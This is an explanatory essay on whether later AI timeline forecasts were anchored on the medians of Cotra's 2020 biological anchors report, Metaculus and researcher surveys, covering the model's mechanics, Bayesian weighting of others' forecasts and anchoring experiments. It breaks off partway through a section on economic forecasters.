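# Whether later AI forecasts were anchored on the medians of influential earlier reports

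## The 2050 median and the early AGI dates

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability or have a given effect on the world. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that gave even odds of AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution by about 2050. That year, users of the forecasting website Metaculus were also predicting when artificial general intelligence would arrive, and researchers had already answered surveys on similar questions. Many of these dates were close together. Later forecasters may have worked out their own dates independently, or they may have started from one of these early figures and adjusted it.

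Whether later forecasts were anchored on earlier ones affects how much their agreement should count as evidence. Suppose ten people study different evidence and all arrive near 2050. Each is a partial check on the others, and the cluster deserves more trust than any one forecast. If nine of them had read the tenth person's report and moved its date by a few years, there would be little more than one forecast, and any mistake in it would affect all ten. In *Biological Anchors*, a long review of Cotra's work on his blog, Scott Alexander (2022) admitted he was nervous that Cotra's various methods, and other people with other methods or none, all seemed to land on 2050 "give or take a decade or two". He wrote that an optimist could point to the 371 known proofs of Pythagoras's theorem, which agree because the theorem is true, but that a pessimist might be more suspicious.

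A forecaster's *median date* is the year by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened. People easily mistake it for a prediction that the event will happen in that year. Cotra's model, for example, implied roughly a 50% chance of the event by 2050, a one-in-six chance by 2036, and a one-in-five chance that it would not happen this century.

Cotra forecast when *transformative AI* (TAI) would arrive, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. As a yardstick, she used economic growth of about 30% a year, ten times today's rate of about 3%. AI could cause such growth by taking over a wide range of jobs, or by speeding up research so much that some other new technology transformed the economy a few years later.

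*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can. There is no agreed test for it, so anyone who asks for an AGI date has to define the term, and the definitions vary a good deal. A system might meet one of these definitions years before it visibly affected economic growth.

### How the biological anchors report reaches a date

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when a developer could afford the computation needed to train a single "transformative model", rather than trying to date TAI directly. A transformative model is one whose copies, running in large numbers, would have a transformative effect. The estimate depends on how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020 and on when somebody could pay for it.

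Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology, which are the "anchors" of the title. The psychological bias called anchoring is a separate matter. The unit throughout is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. The largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, took about 10²³ FLOP.

Most of the weight in the model rests on estimates that treat a transformative model as a very large version of an ordinary neural network. Cotra took the human brain to perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and supposed that the model would need about ten times as much. She counted this per "subjective second", the time in which a model handles as much material as a person handles in one second. Existing networks show a fairly steady ratio between the work they do and the number of adjustable values, or parameters,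 that they contain. That ratio implied about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Bigger networks also need more training examples, and Cotra wrote the total as

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

Here F is the FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples, where K is about 1,700 and α is about 0.8. H is the "effective horizon", which is roughly how many subjective seconds must pass before anyone can tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

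Cotra worked through a small example, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed at least 3 billion parameters, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour. Under her formula, training would take about 65 billion hour-long examples and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost $200 million in 2020. She thought it unsurprising that nobody had done it at that price.

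The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. If a model can learn nearly everything useful by predicting the next word, feedback comes within a second or so. But she thought a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Natural selection seems to have shaped that ability over generations lasting months or years, and training a model to have it might require examples of similar length. The horizon might still be shorter, because human supervisors can reward behaviour they expect to pay off later, and a developer may be able to build long chains of reasoning out of short steps. Cotra made separate estimates for short horizons (one second to about 17 minutes), medium ones (up to about a week and a half) and long ones (up to 32 years).

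Her other comparisons are simpler, and she spent less time on them:

- **Lifetime.** A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the billion seconds from birth to age 32 performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, partly because AI systems need far more data than a child does. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had read the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of text.
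- **Genome.** The human genome holds about 750 million bytes. This estimate keeps the brain-sized computation and the long horizon but assumes only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, since evolution found large brains by searching among small genomes.
- **Evolution.** Cotra supposed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's, for the 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons first appeared. All that activity comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

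Cotra then adjusted the estimates for the fact that no one had yet built TAI. If 10²³ FLOP were enough, some company would presumably have built it already, so she ruled out everything below that level. She also reduced the probability of values between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with smaller reductions for higher values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime estimate's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon estimate's, and very little from the others. Finally, she weighted the six estimates by how plausible she judged each one to be.

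| Estimate | What it compares training with | Median FLOP (2020 methods) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain growing up, scaled up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model with feedback in seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A brain-sized model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized model with feedback in hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
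| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized model with feedback in months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than evolution used | not estimated | 10% |

For the last row, Cotra assumed that TAI would not arrive this century, which alone caps the probability of TAI by 2100 at 90%.

The other half of the model concerns money. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022), an illustrated summary by a research group that studies trends in AI, sets out the trends Cotra projected. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between the six estimates. This was slower than past progress in image recognition, where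 the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had fallen 44-fold in about seven years. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to rise rapidly to about $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years up to 1% of the largest national economy.

Under the medium-horizon estimate, a training run needs 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the run would have cost $300 quadrillion, far more than all the wealth in the world. Over the next 25 years, falling prices would cut that cost by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms would cut it by about 1,000 again, leaving roughly $300 billion in 2045. Spending would start at $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it reached a ceiling of 1% of the American economy. With the economy growing at 3% a year, that ceiling would be a little over $400 billion in 2045, and spending would already have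 reached it, so the run becomes affordable at about that point. Cotra made this comparison for each year from 2025 to 2100, using the whole distribution of possible requirements instead of a single number, which gave a probability for every year.

### Why the same median appears as 2050, 2052, 2053 and 2055

Epoch AI reports that the model gives an 8% chance of TAI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The figure usually given for 2036 is about 15%, although the spreadsheet shows a little over 17%.

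The probability passes 50% in about 2052, the year Alexander printed, though others who have looked for the median in the spreadsheet report 2053. The probability rises by only a point or two a year then, so a small difference in reading the curve is enough to explain the gap. Cotra gave her own median as 2050, preferring a round number because it did not suggest more precision than the model had. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, rounded up. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), a summary for lay readers, he wrote that the chance reaches about 50% by 2055. All four years describe the same result and all were in circulation, so a later forecast of 2052 or 2053 could also have been anchored on that result.

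Cotra also ran the model with the most conservative and most aggressive inputs she thought reasonable, which gave medians of about 2090 and about 2040, respectively. She thought any probability from 2% to 45% could be defended for TAI by 2036. People tended to quote the single median year rather than this wide range.

Alexander tried changing the inputs himself. He gave more weight to the lifetime estimate and none to the genome estimate, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth of Cotra's, assumed slower economic growth and slower falls in hardware prices, and made algorithms improve faster. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. He took this to mean that the changes "don't really do much", but some of them make the median earlier and others make it later, so the test is weaker evidence of the model's stability than it might seem.

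He was also struck that four of the six estimates gave dates within twenty years of 2050, even though they assume very different computation requirements. The largest of Cotra's six medians for that requirement is about 10¹³ times the smallest. Much of the agreement comes from the model's structure. While the trends in prices, algorithms and spending all continue, what a developer can afford grows tenfold about every two and a half years, and once spending reaches its ceiling, tenfold growth still takes only four years. A requirement a thousand times larger therefore delays the date by only about a decade. Because all six estimates use the same three trends, an error in any one trend would shift all the dates together, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among six independent forecasts would be.

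### How Cotra and Karnofsky said to read it

Cotra released the report cautiously. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that announced it, she described the numbers as "very much in flux", warned of possible errors and said that the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She asked readers not to spread it widely in a "low-bandwidth" way, such as by posting its main charts on social media. But according to Epoch AI's summary, the report is more than 200 pages long with appendices, and few people had probably read it in full, even though it had probably had a major influence on the views of many AI safety researchers. People who knew only the headline date were missing the reasoning behind it and the range around it.

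The model estimates when a training run for TAI becomes affordable. TAI could come later, because someone still has to design the training, gather the data and put the result to use, and regulation might slow all of it. It could also come sooner, if researchers found a cheaper route than brute-force training. Cotra expected the model to be too aggressive about the next few years, when unforeseen obstacles matter most, and too conservative about dates more than fifty years away, by which time the field would probably have found other methods. She thought it most useful for the period in between, which includes its median.

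Karnofsky went further in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), an essay addressed mainly to sceptics. He agreed with most of the weaknesses people had raised with him about Cotra's model. It treats TAI as the product of one enormous run of trial and error, but he thought it more likely that many narrower systems would gradually take on more of the work of science. It also treats computation as the only serious obstacle, which he thought was probably wrong. He contrasted it with climate models, whose builders try to include every major influence on temperature to arrive at a best guess. Cotra's model leaves out factors that are already identifiable and almost certain to matter, so in his view nobody should use it to pick the most likely year.

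On the model's projections, developers could afford nearly the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing by 2060, and they would have had forty years to solve any remaining problems. Karnofsky would therefore be "at least mildly surprised" if TAI had not arrived by then. On most subjects he would translate mild surprise into a probability of 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% here because he thought so dramatic a claim carried a burden of proof. He put the chance of TAI by 2100 at two in three, and the chance by 2036 at no less than 10%.

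For each number, he gave a range of views that he could respect. The range was 25% to 75% for 2060, and a third to about 90% for 2100. For 2036, he had little sympathy for views below 10% or above 50%.

Karnofsky's reading weakens the case for treating 2050 as a target, but the essay still gives readers a set of probabilities as a reference point and a sense of how far from them a reasonable forecast can be. At the time, a median before 2036 was outside that range. Karnofsky's own numbers also stayed close to Cotra's. In his lay summary, he judged her model more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive, which by itself would argue for an earlier date. He nevertheless kept best guesses "similar to those of Bio Anchors", saying he preferred to err on the conservative side.

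Other readers wanted the model to play a larger role. One of them, in a review attached to Cotra's announcement, called it the best thing ever written on AI timelines and argued that everyone should start from it and change the inputs they disagreed with, rather than merely average its date with dates from other methods. Many people did at least treat it as a starting point. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* described it as "the canonical model that many people refer to". In 2026, Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* still ranked it as the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s, though he no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible.

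### Metaculus and the researcher surveys

Besides Cotra's date, later forecasters could have started from one on Metaculus, which combines its users' probabilities into a forecast called the community prediction. Two Metaculus questions, both from 2020, became standard references for AGI. The first is when a single "weakly general" system will pass four tests: a Turing test, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and an old Atari game. The second has harder tests, including a two-hour Turing test with expert questioners and the assembly of a model car by a robot under the system's control. Neither question requires any effect on the economy, so a system could satisfy both while growth stayed at 3%.

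In early 2022, Alexander reported that the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus was 2052, which matched Cotra's unrounded figure. He remarked that the Metaculus forecasters could have read her report.

He could not say that of the best-known survey, for which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 352 AI researchers in 2016. That was four years before Cotra's draft, so if there was any borrowing, Cotra or her readers borrowed from the survey. The survey asked about machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This condition is stricter than TAI in one respect, since AI that automated only scientific research might transform the world while people still did much of the physical work. It is looser in another, because the machines need only be possible, not in use. The median answer was about 2062, but it varied a great deal with the wording of the question.

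## What anchoring would look like, and what else looks the same

Suppose someone read Cotra's report in 2021 and then gave 2044 as their own median for TAI. That is fairly close to her median of 2050, and several things could explain it.

Later forecasters might have anchored on an earlier report's median. *Anchoring* means seeing a number and then giving it more weight than it deserves as evidence. Typically a person starts from the number, adjusts it as they think of reasons it is too high or too low, and stops too soon. Psychologists have measured this in many other kinds of estimate, and it can happen even when the person doesn't respect the source of the number.

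They might have *deferred* to Cotra, which means moving towards her date because they trusted her, without judging the argument behind it. This can be sensible, since she had spent far longer on the question than most of her readers. Someone who knows they are deferring can also try to state their *independent impression*, the forecast they would give from arguments and evidence alone, before allowing for what other people believe. An impression can still be independent if it draws on other people's arguments, as long as the forecaster finds the arguments themselves convincing.

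Later forecasters might simply have looked at the same evidence as the earlier reports. Anyone could see how fast computation was getting cheaper and what GPT-3 could do, and two people who extend the same trends will get similar dates even if they have never heard of each other.

Or they might have reused her method. If they changed the weights on the six estimates in her spreadsheet but kept her trends in prices, algorithms and spending, they did a real calculation with mostly her inputs. They would tend to get a date near hers without relying on hers, and they would repeat any mistakes in her model.

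People who quote a date seldom explain which of these they did. Sam Clarke suggested wording that would help in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022), a short post on a forum for effective altruists. One person might say that they had spent half an hour putting their own numbers into the biological anchors framework and got 2030, but didn't know whether they accepted its assumptions. Another might say that they just deferred to Cotra. Clarke suspected that people were treating one another's dates as independent, when everything they knew about the subject came from perhaps ten people.

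That mistake can make people far too confident. One commenter on Clarke's post described a rule in which someone with no evidence of their own on a question multiplies their odds by the odds of each forecast they hear. Suppose you start at even odds that AGI will arrive by 2050, and ten people each tell you 60%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If all ten worked independently, your odds should rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. If nine of them got their figure from the tenth, your probability should be 60%.

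Another commenter thought that people often defer without noticing. They hear that AI is a certain number of years away for various technical reasons and believe they are weighing the reasons, when they are mostly using them as an excuse to adopt the number. The speaker may also have left out the counterarguments. If this is common, forecasters' own accounts of how they reached a date are useful but not decisive evidence.

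### How much weight an earlier date deserves

A simple formula makes the difference between anchoring and reasonable trust more exact. Write the later forecast as

F = wA + (1 − w)E

where A is the earlier median, E is the date the forecaster would have reached on their own, and w is the weight they give to the earlier median. A forecaster with w = 0 ignores the earlier date, and one with w = 1 copies it.

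Some weight on A is rational, because a careful person's forecast is evidence. The right amount depends on how far off each date is likely to be. If the errors in A and E are independent, with typical sizes (standard deviations) of σ_A and σ_E, the combined forecast is most accurate when

w = σ_E² / (σ_A² + σ_E²)

If A is 2050 with a typical error of 15 years, and E is 2035 with a typical error of 10 years, then w is 100 / (225 + 100), or about 0.31, and F is just short of 2040. F has a typical error of about 8.3 years, smaller than that of either date alone. So a forecaster who had worked out 2035, then saw 2050 and moved to 2040, would have done nothing wrong.

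If the same forecaster had answered 2044, they would have moved nine of the fifteen years from their own date to the earlier one, so w = 0.6, about twice the weight the earlier date deserved. The typical error of their forecast would be about 9.8 years, and nearly all the benefit of a second opinion would be lost. On these figures, anchoring accounts for the extra four years or so of movement.

An outsider can rarely do this calculation, because it requires E and both errors, and forecasters usually publish only F. If the forecaster thought their own estimate of 2035 could easily be 18 years out, a weight of about 0.6 would be correct, and the same published year, 2044, would be a sensible forecast.

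The formula also assumes that the errors are independent, and they won't be if both forecasters relied on the same trends. If the correlation between the errors is ρ, the best weight becomes

w = (σ_E² − ρσ_Aσ_E) / (σ_A² + σ_E² − 2ρσ_Aσ_E)

If the typical errors stay the same but have a correlation of 0.5, the earlier date should get a weight of only 0.14, and the best forecast is about 2037. At a correlation of two thirds, the earlier date should get no weight. Someone who uses Cotra's price trend to work out their own date and then averages that date with hers counts the trend twice.

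It is also hard to estimate w when A and E are close together, because every value of w then gives much the same answer. At the end of *Biological Anchors*, Alexander asked how far Cotra's report should move him. He started from a mixture of the Metaculus forecast (which he put somewhere in the 2040s), the survey by Grace and colleagues (somewhere in the 2060s), and the opinions of a few people he trusted. Cotra's date in the 2050s was "basically just the average thing I already believed", so he didn't bother to work out an adjustment, and nobody could tell from his final view how much weight he gave her report.

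### A run of revisions in one direction

A single forecast gives little evidence of anchoring, but some forecasters have published several. An anchored forecaster might revise by *partial adjustment*, moving only part of the way from an old number to the one the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports 2035, and a forecaster who starts at 2050 closes 40% of the remaining gap with each revision. They move to 2044, then 2040.4, then 2038.2. The revisions are 6 years, 3.6 years and 2.2 years, all towards earlier dates and each smaller than the last. All three respond to evidence that was available at the start.

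Suppose another forecaster makes no such mistake but receives the evidence in pieces. They also start at 2050, with a typical error of 15 years. They then find three independent pieces of evidence, one at a time, each pointing to 2035 with a typical error of about 18 years. Each time, they combine the new piece with their current view using the correct weights.

| Forecaster | Start | First revision | Second revision | Third revision |
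|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes 40% of the gap to 2035 each time | 2050 | 2044 | 2040.4 | 2038.2 |
| Gives each new piece of evidence its correct weight | 2050 | 2044 | 2041.4 | 2040 |

The second forecaster's revisions also shrink, because each new piece of evidence is a smaller share of the total. Nobody could reliably distinguish the two forecasters by their predicted dates alone, especially once both had rounded those dates.

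The two forecasters differ in whether their later revisions were predictable. Anyone who had looked at the same evidence could have predicted the partial adjuster's next two revisions. After moving to 2044, the second forecaster thinks the next piece of evidence is as likely to point later as earlier, and keeps moving in one direction only because the new evidence happens to point that way. Showing partial adjustment therefore requires showing that the later revisions came without enough new evidence to explain them.

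Counting revisions is a weak test for anchoring. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, four in a row would share a direction one time in eight by chance. Ten forecasters who all moved their forecasts earlier four times would add little evidence if they were all reading about the same new models, because their revisions would not be independent.

### Which revisions ought to be unpredictable

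According to a well-known rule, rational people shouldn't be able to predict how they will change their minds, because they could make the change now. Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computing power Cotra used, argued in a 2023 essay that this popular version of the rule is wrong, because the direction of a change can be quite predictable as long as the average of the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, is zero. His subject was the probability that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe, but the reasoning applies to any probability.

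His simplest example is a person who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They should be 99% sure that their confidence will rise, but it can rise by only one percentage point. There is also a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the expected change is zero.

Carlsmith thought that people fail to update in advance when a future development is easy to predict but hard to feel. Suppose someone is 80% confident that a future model, GPT-6 in his example, will be "scary smart". They will put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If they say 10% today because the danger still seems remote, they can expect to become much more worried on average, and should be more worried already. The equivalent mistake about timelines would be to expect much better language models within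 two years and know that seeing them would raise one's probability of TAI by 2036, but not raise it until they arrived. A forecaster who did this would repeatedly revise in one direction without being anchored on anyone's estimate.

The rule also implies that a person should never think there is more than a 1-in-x chance that their probability will later be x times as high. Somebody who accepted the roughly 15% that Cotra's model gave for TAI by 2036 should have seen at most a one-in-three chance of ever reaching 45%. If many people who started at 15% later passed 45%, either the news was surprising or their starting figure was too low.

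Within these limits, a person can expect their forecast to move away from what they think will happen. Carlsmith took an example from Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers. You are in a boat and think it 80% likely that there is a waterfall ahead. If there is one, you have a 10% chance of dying, so your overall risk is 8%. You will pass a sign a mile downstream if there is no waterfall. You expect to see no sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%, even though you expect to survive.

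He had broken the rule himself. In 2021 he put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. These figures implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe once such systems existed, but he realised he would be far more worried by then. He soon more than doubled his estimate. By his own rule, he should have thought this less than 50% likely in advance. He wasn't sure that new evidence explained the increase, and preferred to admit a mistake.

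Carlsmith warned against using the rule to slow down a correction. Someone who once gave a tiny probability and now thinks 20% is right may settle on a lower number because their earlier self would have considered such a large change almost impossible. But the earlier number may have been wrong, and the person may never have worked out how they expected it to change. Holding back to stay consistent would be anchoring on one's own past forecast.

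All of this applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as TAI by 2050, but median dates do not follow the same rule. A forecaster in 2020 who thinks TAI has the same chance of arriving every year, about 2.3%, has a median of 2050. If TAI has not arrived by 2030 and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the yearly chance is unchanged, so the median is still 30 years away and has moved to 2060. The probability of TAI by 2050 has fallen from 50% to 37%, because only 20 years remain.

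In 2020 this forecaster could have predicted that their median would move one year later each year as long as TAI did not arrive. The probability is still consistent with the rule. There was a 21% chance that TAI would arrive in those ten years, which would have raised the probability to 100%, and a 79% chance that it would not, which would have lowered the probability to 37%. The weighted average of these is 50%, the same as the original probability.

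Forecasters can also expect their medians to move earlier. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that current methods will work, in which case TAI will arrive between 2030 and 2050, with every year equally likely. Otherwise, it will not arrive before 2080. Their median is about 2047. If they expect to find out soon whether current methods work, there is a 60% chance that their median will soon move to 2040 and a 40% chance that it will move beyond 2080. Forecasters who started with this view and learned that current methods work would all move their medians earlier without having reasoned badly.

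Changes in a probability for a fixed year are therefore a better test of anchoring than changes in the medians that people usually quote.

### The claim that AI is always thirty years away

Besides Cotra's number or the forecaster's own earlier one, the bias may come from a tendency to pick a date a few decades away, regardless of what one has read. If so, Cotra's date and the later ones could be similar because the same habit produced them all.

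Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, made this charge against Cotra's report in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay is an imaginary conversation between him and various forecasters, including Open Philanthropy. He asks whether the report puts AGI about thirty years away, and learns that its median is 2050. He then cites what he calls a law generalised by the writer Charles Platt, that any AI forecast puts strong AI thirty years after the date of the forecast. When his imaginary opponents mention that they assumed the computation needed would halve every two to three years, he replies that he had been wondering which adjustable assumptions let them hit the "psychologically overdetermined final figure of '30 years'". Most of the essay, however, attacks the use of biology to predict AI at all.

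The accusation is that a forecaster with enough uncertain inputs can, in good faith, choose values that make the answer look reasonable. In the formula, E would then be biased before the forecaster gave any weight to A.

Yudkowsky has his opponents reply that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have pointed to around 2050. If that is right, the method produces a fixed date, whereas the habit he describes always puts the date the same number of years away. This suggests a test using forecasts made in different years. Someone who habitually predicts a date thirty years away would say 2050 in 2020 and 2055 in 2025, while someone anchored on Cotra's report would stay near 2050 in both years.

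The source cited for the supposed law doesn't support it. Yudkowsky traced the law to Vinge (1993), *Technological Singularity*, a NASA symposium talk in which the novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. But Vinge credited Platt only with remarking that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. That describes how long people had been making such predictions, not how far ahead they were predicting. To avoid the same vagueness, Vinge added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

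Not all of the best-known predictions were thirty years out either. *Biological Anchors* notes that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would come by 2010, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that it would come in 2023. Both dates were 22 years away. The website *Timeline of AI timelines* lists a prediction by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon that machines would do any human work within twenty years, and a 1965 prediction by the mathematician Irving John Good of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

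Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the year given a 50% chance if there was one and the midpoint if the prediction was a range. He and Sotala then counted the years from when each prediction was made to the year it gave. The gap was between 16 and 25 years for 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

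They called the figure for experts weak evidence that experts prefer that range. They were more struck by how closely experts and non-experts matched, and took this as a strong hint that both groups choose dates through similar psychological processes. A common explanation for the range is that a date 15 to 25 years off makes a researcher's work seem relevant but is too distant to embarrass them during their current career. They also tested whether people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for this, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

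These numbers do not support a thirty-year law. In *AI timeline predictions are we getting better*, a blog post on the same data, Armstrong wrote that a stereotype of 20 to 30 years didn't really fit but 15 to 25 did. Cotra's median was 30 years away when she published it, outside the most popular range. About two thirds of the experts were also outside it, and their predictions were commonly fifty years apart. Forecasters may prefer dates a couple of decades away, but that preference is too loose to explain why Cotra got 2050 and not 2040 or 2065.

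The research group AI Impacts later corrected the dataset. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the predicted number of years until AI. If everyone had predicted the same date, later predictions would have put AI fewer years away, and the correlation would have been strongly negative. A correlation near zero fits better with predictions that always put AI about the same number of years away. But most of the predictions came from the last decade or two of the period, and AI Impacts cautioned that the correlation reveals little about long-term trends. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* also reports that predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, though the six made before 1980 were probably more optimistic.

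Matthew Barnett, who studies AI forecasting, tested the thirty-year version after Yudkowsky's essay appeared, and Alexander's review reports the results. A trend line through all the predictions did not match the law well, and it implied that a forecast made in 2020 would put AI more than thirty years away. Barnett then dropped every prediction later than 2100, which he admitted was arbitrary. The match improved, and the median prediction was 25 years ahead of the date it was made. Alexander thought it was roughly true that the average predicted date had moved later by about a year per year since 1960, but not obviously true since 1980. He was unsure whether the gap between 25 years and Cotra's 32, counting from 2020 to 2052, was enough to show that her forecast did not simply follow the law.

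People were also giving dates near 2050 long before Cotra's report. At a conference on AGI in January 2011, participants' median estimate for human-level AI was 2050, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*. A few years later, AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions* said that recent surveys "pretty reliably" predicted AI between 2040 and 2050. A forecaster who said 2050 in 2021 may therefore have anchored on a survey, or just on a round mid-century date, and Cotra may have done the same.

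More recent forecasts are too early to fit a habit of always placing AI thirty years away, which would have given dates in the mid-2050s. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, only about five years ahead, and 90% expected it by 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander put the range of current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. These forecasts are also too early for the simplest kind of anchoring, in which people stay near 2050 whatever happens. They don't show whether Cotra's number delayed the move to earlier dates.

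### What would point to anchoring

Repeated revisions in the same direction would be one sign of anchoring, subject to the problems already described. This evidence would be strongest if a forecaster kept raising the probability for a fixed year when there was little news, or kept citing evidence that was already available at the previous revision. Repeated shifts to earlier dates during two years of surprising new models would be very weak evidence. Time passing without TAI tends to push dates later, so it cannot explain repeated shifts to earlier ones.

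Dates might also cluster near the old number more tightly than the evidence warrants. Many people will say 2050 because it is round, so a cluster at 2052 or 2053 would be stronger evidence of anchoring, unless the forecasters had run Cotra's spreadsheet. Giving the same date for events of very different difficulty would also suggest anchoring. A chatbot that passes four tests should arrive earlier than AI that multiplies economic growth by ten, so a forecaster who puts both at 2050 may be remembering a number. To rule out the habit of predicting AI thirty years ahead, one would have to check that the cluster stayed at the same calendar year as time passed.

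An anchored forecast might jump when its source changes. Suppose a forecaster gives a weight of 0.6 to Cotra's median and 0.4 to their own estimate of 2035. If Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040, their forecast would go from 2044 to 2038 without any new evidence about AI. If both forecasters were responding to the same evidence instead, they would tend to move when it came out, and the other forecaster would sometimes move before Cotra. A jump shows dependence on the source, but people who defer to Cotra for good reasons would jump too. We would need some idea of how much trust she deserved to distinguish them from anchored forecasters.

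The best evidence would be a difference in forecasts between people who had seen the old number and similar people who had not. Comparing readers of Cotra's report with non-readers could mislead, because the readers may already have thought differently about AI. The report's arguments may also have persuaded some readers, which would not be anchoring. An experiment could avoid both problems by showing only the date to a random subset of forecasters. A commenter on Clarke's post proposed a similar experiment, which would ask people for their probability, show them someone else's, ask again, and compare the change with the one the multiplication rule recommends. The commenter also suggested varying whether the other probability came from an expert or a layperson, which would show whether people gave more weight to the forecasts that deserved it.

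## Experiments and forecasting records outside AI timelines

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known demonstration of anchoring. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who got a 10 and 45% among people who got a 65. In the formula F = wA + (1 − w)E, that is a weight of about 0.36 (20 points out of 55) on an irrelevant number. The general effect has held up well in later studies. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a blog post about attempts to repeat the classic studies, reports that the Many Labs project asked about 5,000 people to estimate four quantities, after telling them that the true value was above some low number or below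 some high one. The two versions produced clearly different answers, though the gaps were smaller than in the 1995 study the project repeated. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remained large after the researchers allowed for publication bias. At that size, a typical person who sees the high number gives a larger answer than about 80% of those who see the low one.

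The evidence of anchoring is weakest for numbers that are obviously random. The meta-analysis found smaller or no effects for random numbers and when people had an incentive to be accurate. According to the blog post, two experiments in which researchers rolled dice in front of participants found no anchoring, while others that used digits from participants' own social security numbers found a lot.

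Cotra's readers had good reasons to move towards her median, which was not a random number. Anchoring on plausible numbers is the kind that replicates well, but part of the effect may be ordinary learning. The blog post notes that anchors have a large effect on estimates of how many babies are born each day, which most people have no idea about, and a small effect on estimates of the distance from San Francisco to New York. People who sensibly treated the anchor as information would show the same pattern. Hardly anyone has a firm basis for dating TAI, so a previously published date could have a large effect on forecasts, but we can't tell from these experiments how much of that effect would be a mistake.

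Psychologists also disagree about how anchoring works. If people start at the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, their thinking should move in one direction, away from the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no evidence of this in a preregistered study. A forecaster could therefore be anchored on 2050 without making the series of shrinking revisions that partial adjustment predicts.

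### Economic forecasters

Professional economic forecasters know their subject and find out within weeks or months how wrong they were. Campbell and Sharpe (2009), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, tested whether these forecasters were anchored on recent values of the statistics they were predicting. The study used consensus forecasts of monthly economic releases from 1990 to 2006, each combining many people's forecasts, and found them biased towards the previous months' figures across a broad range of statistics.

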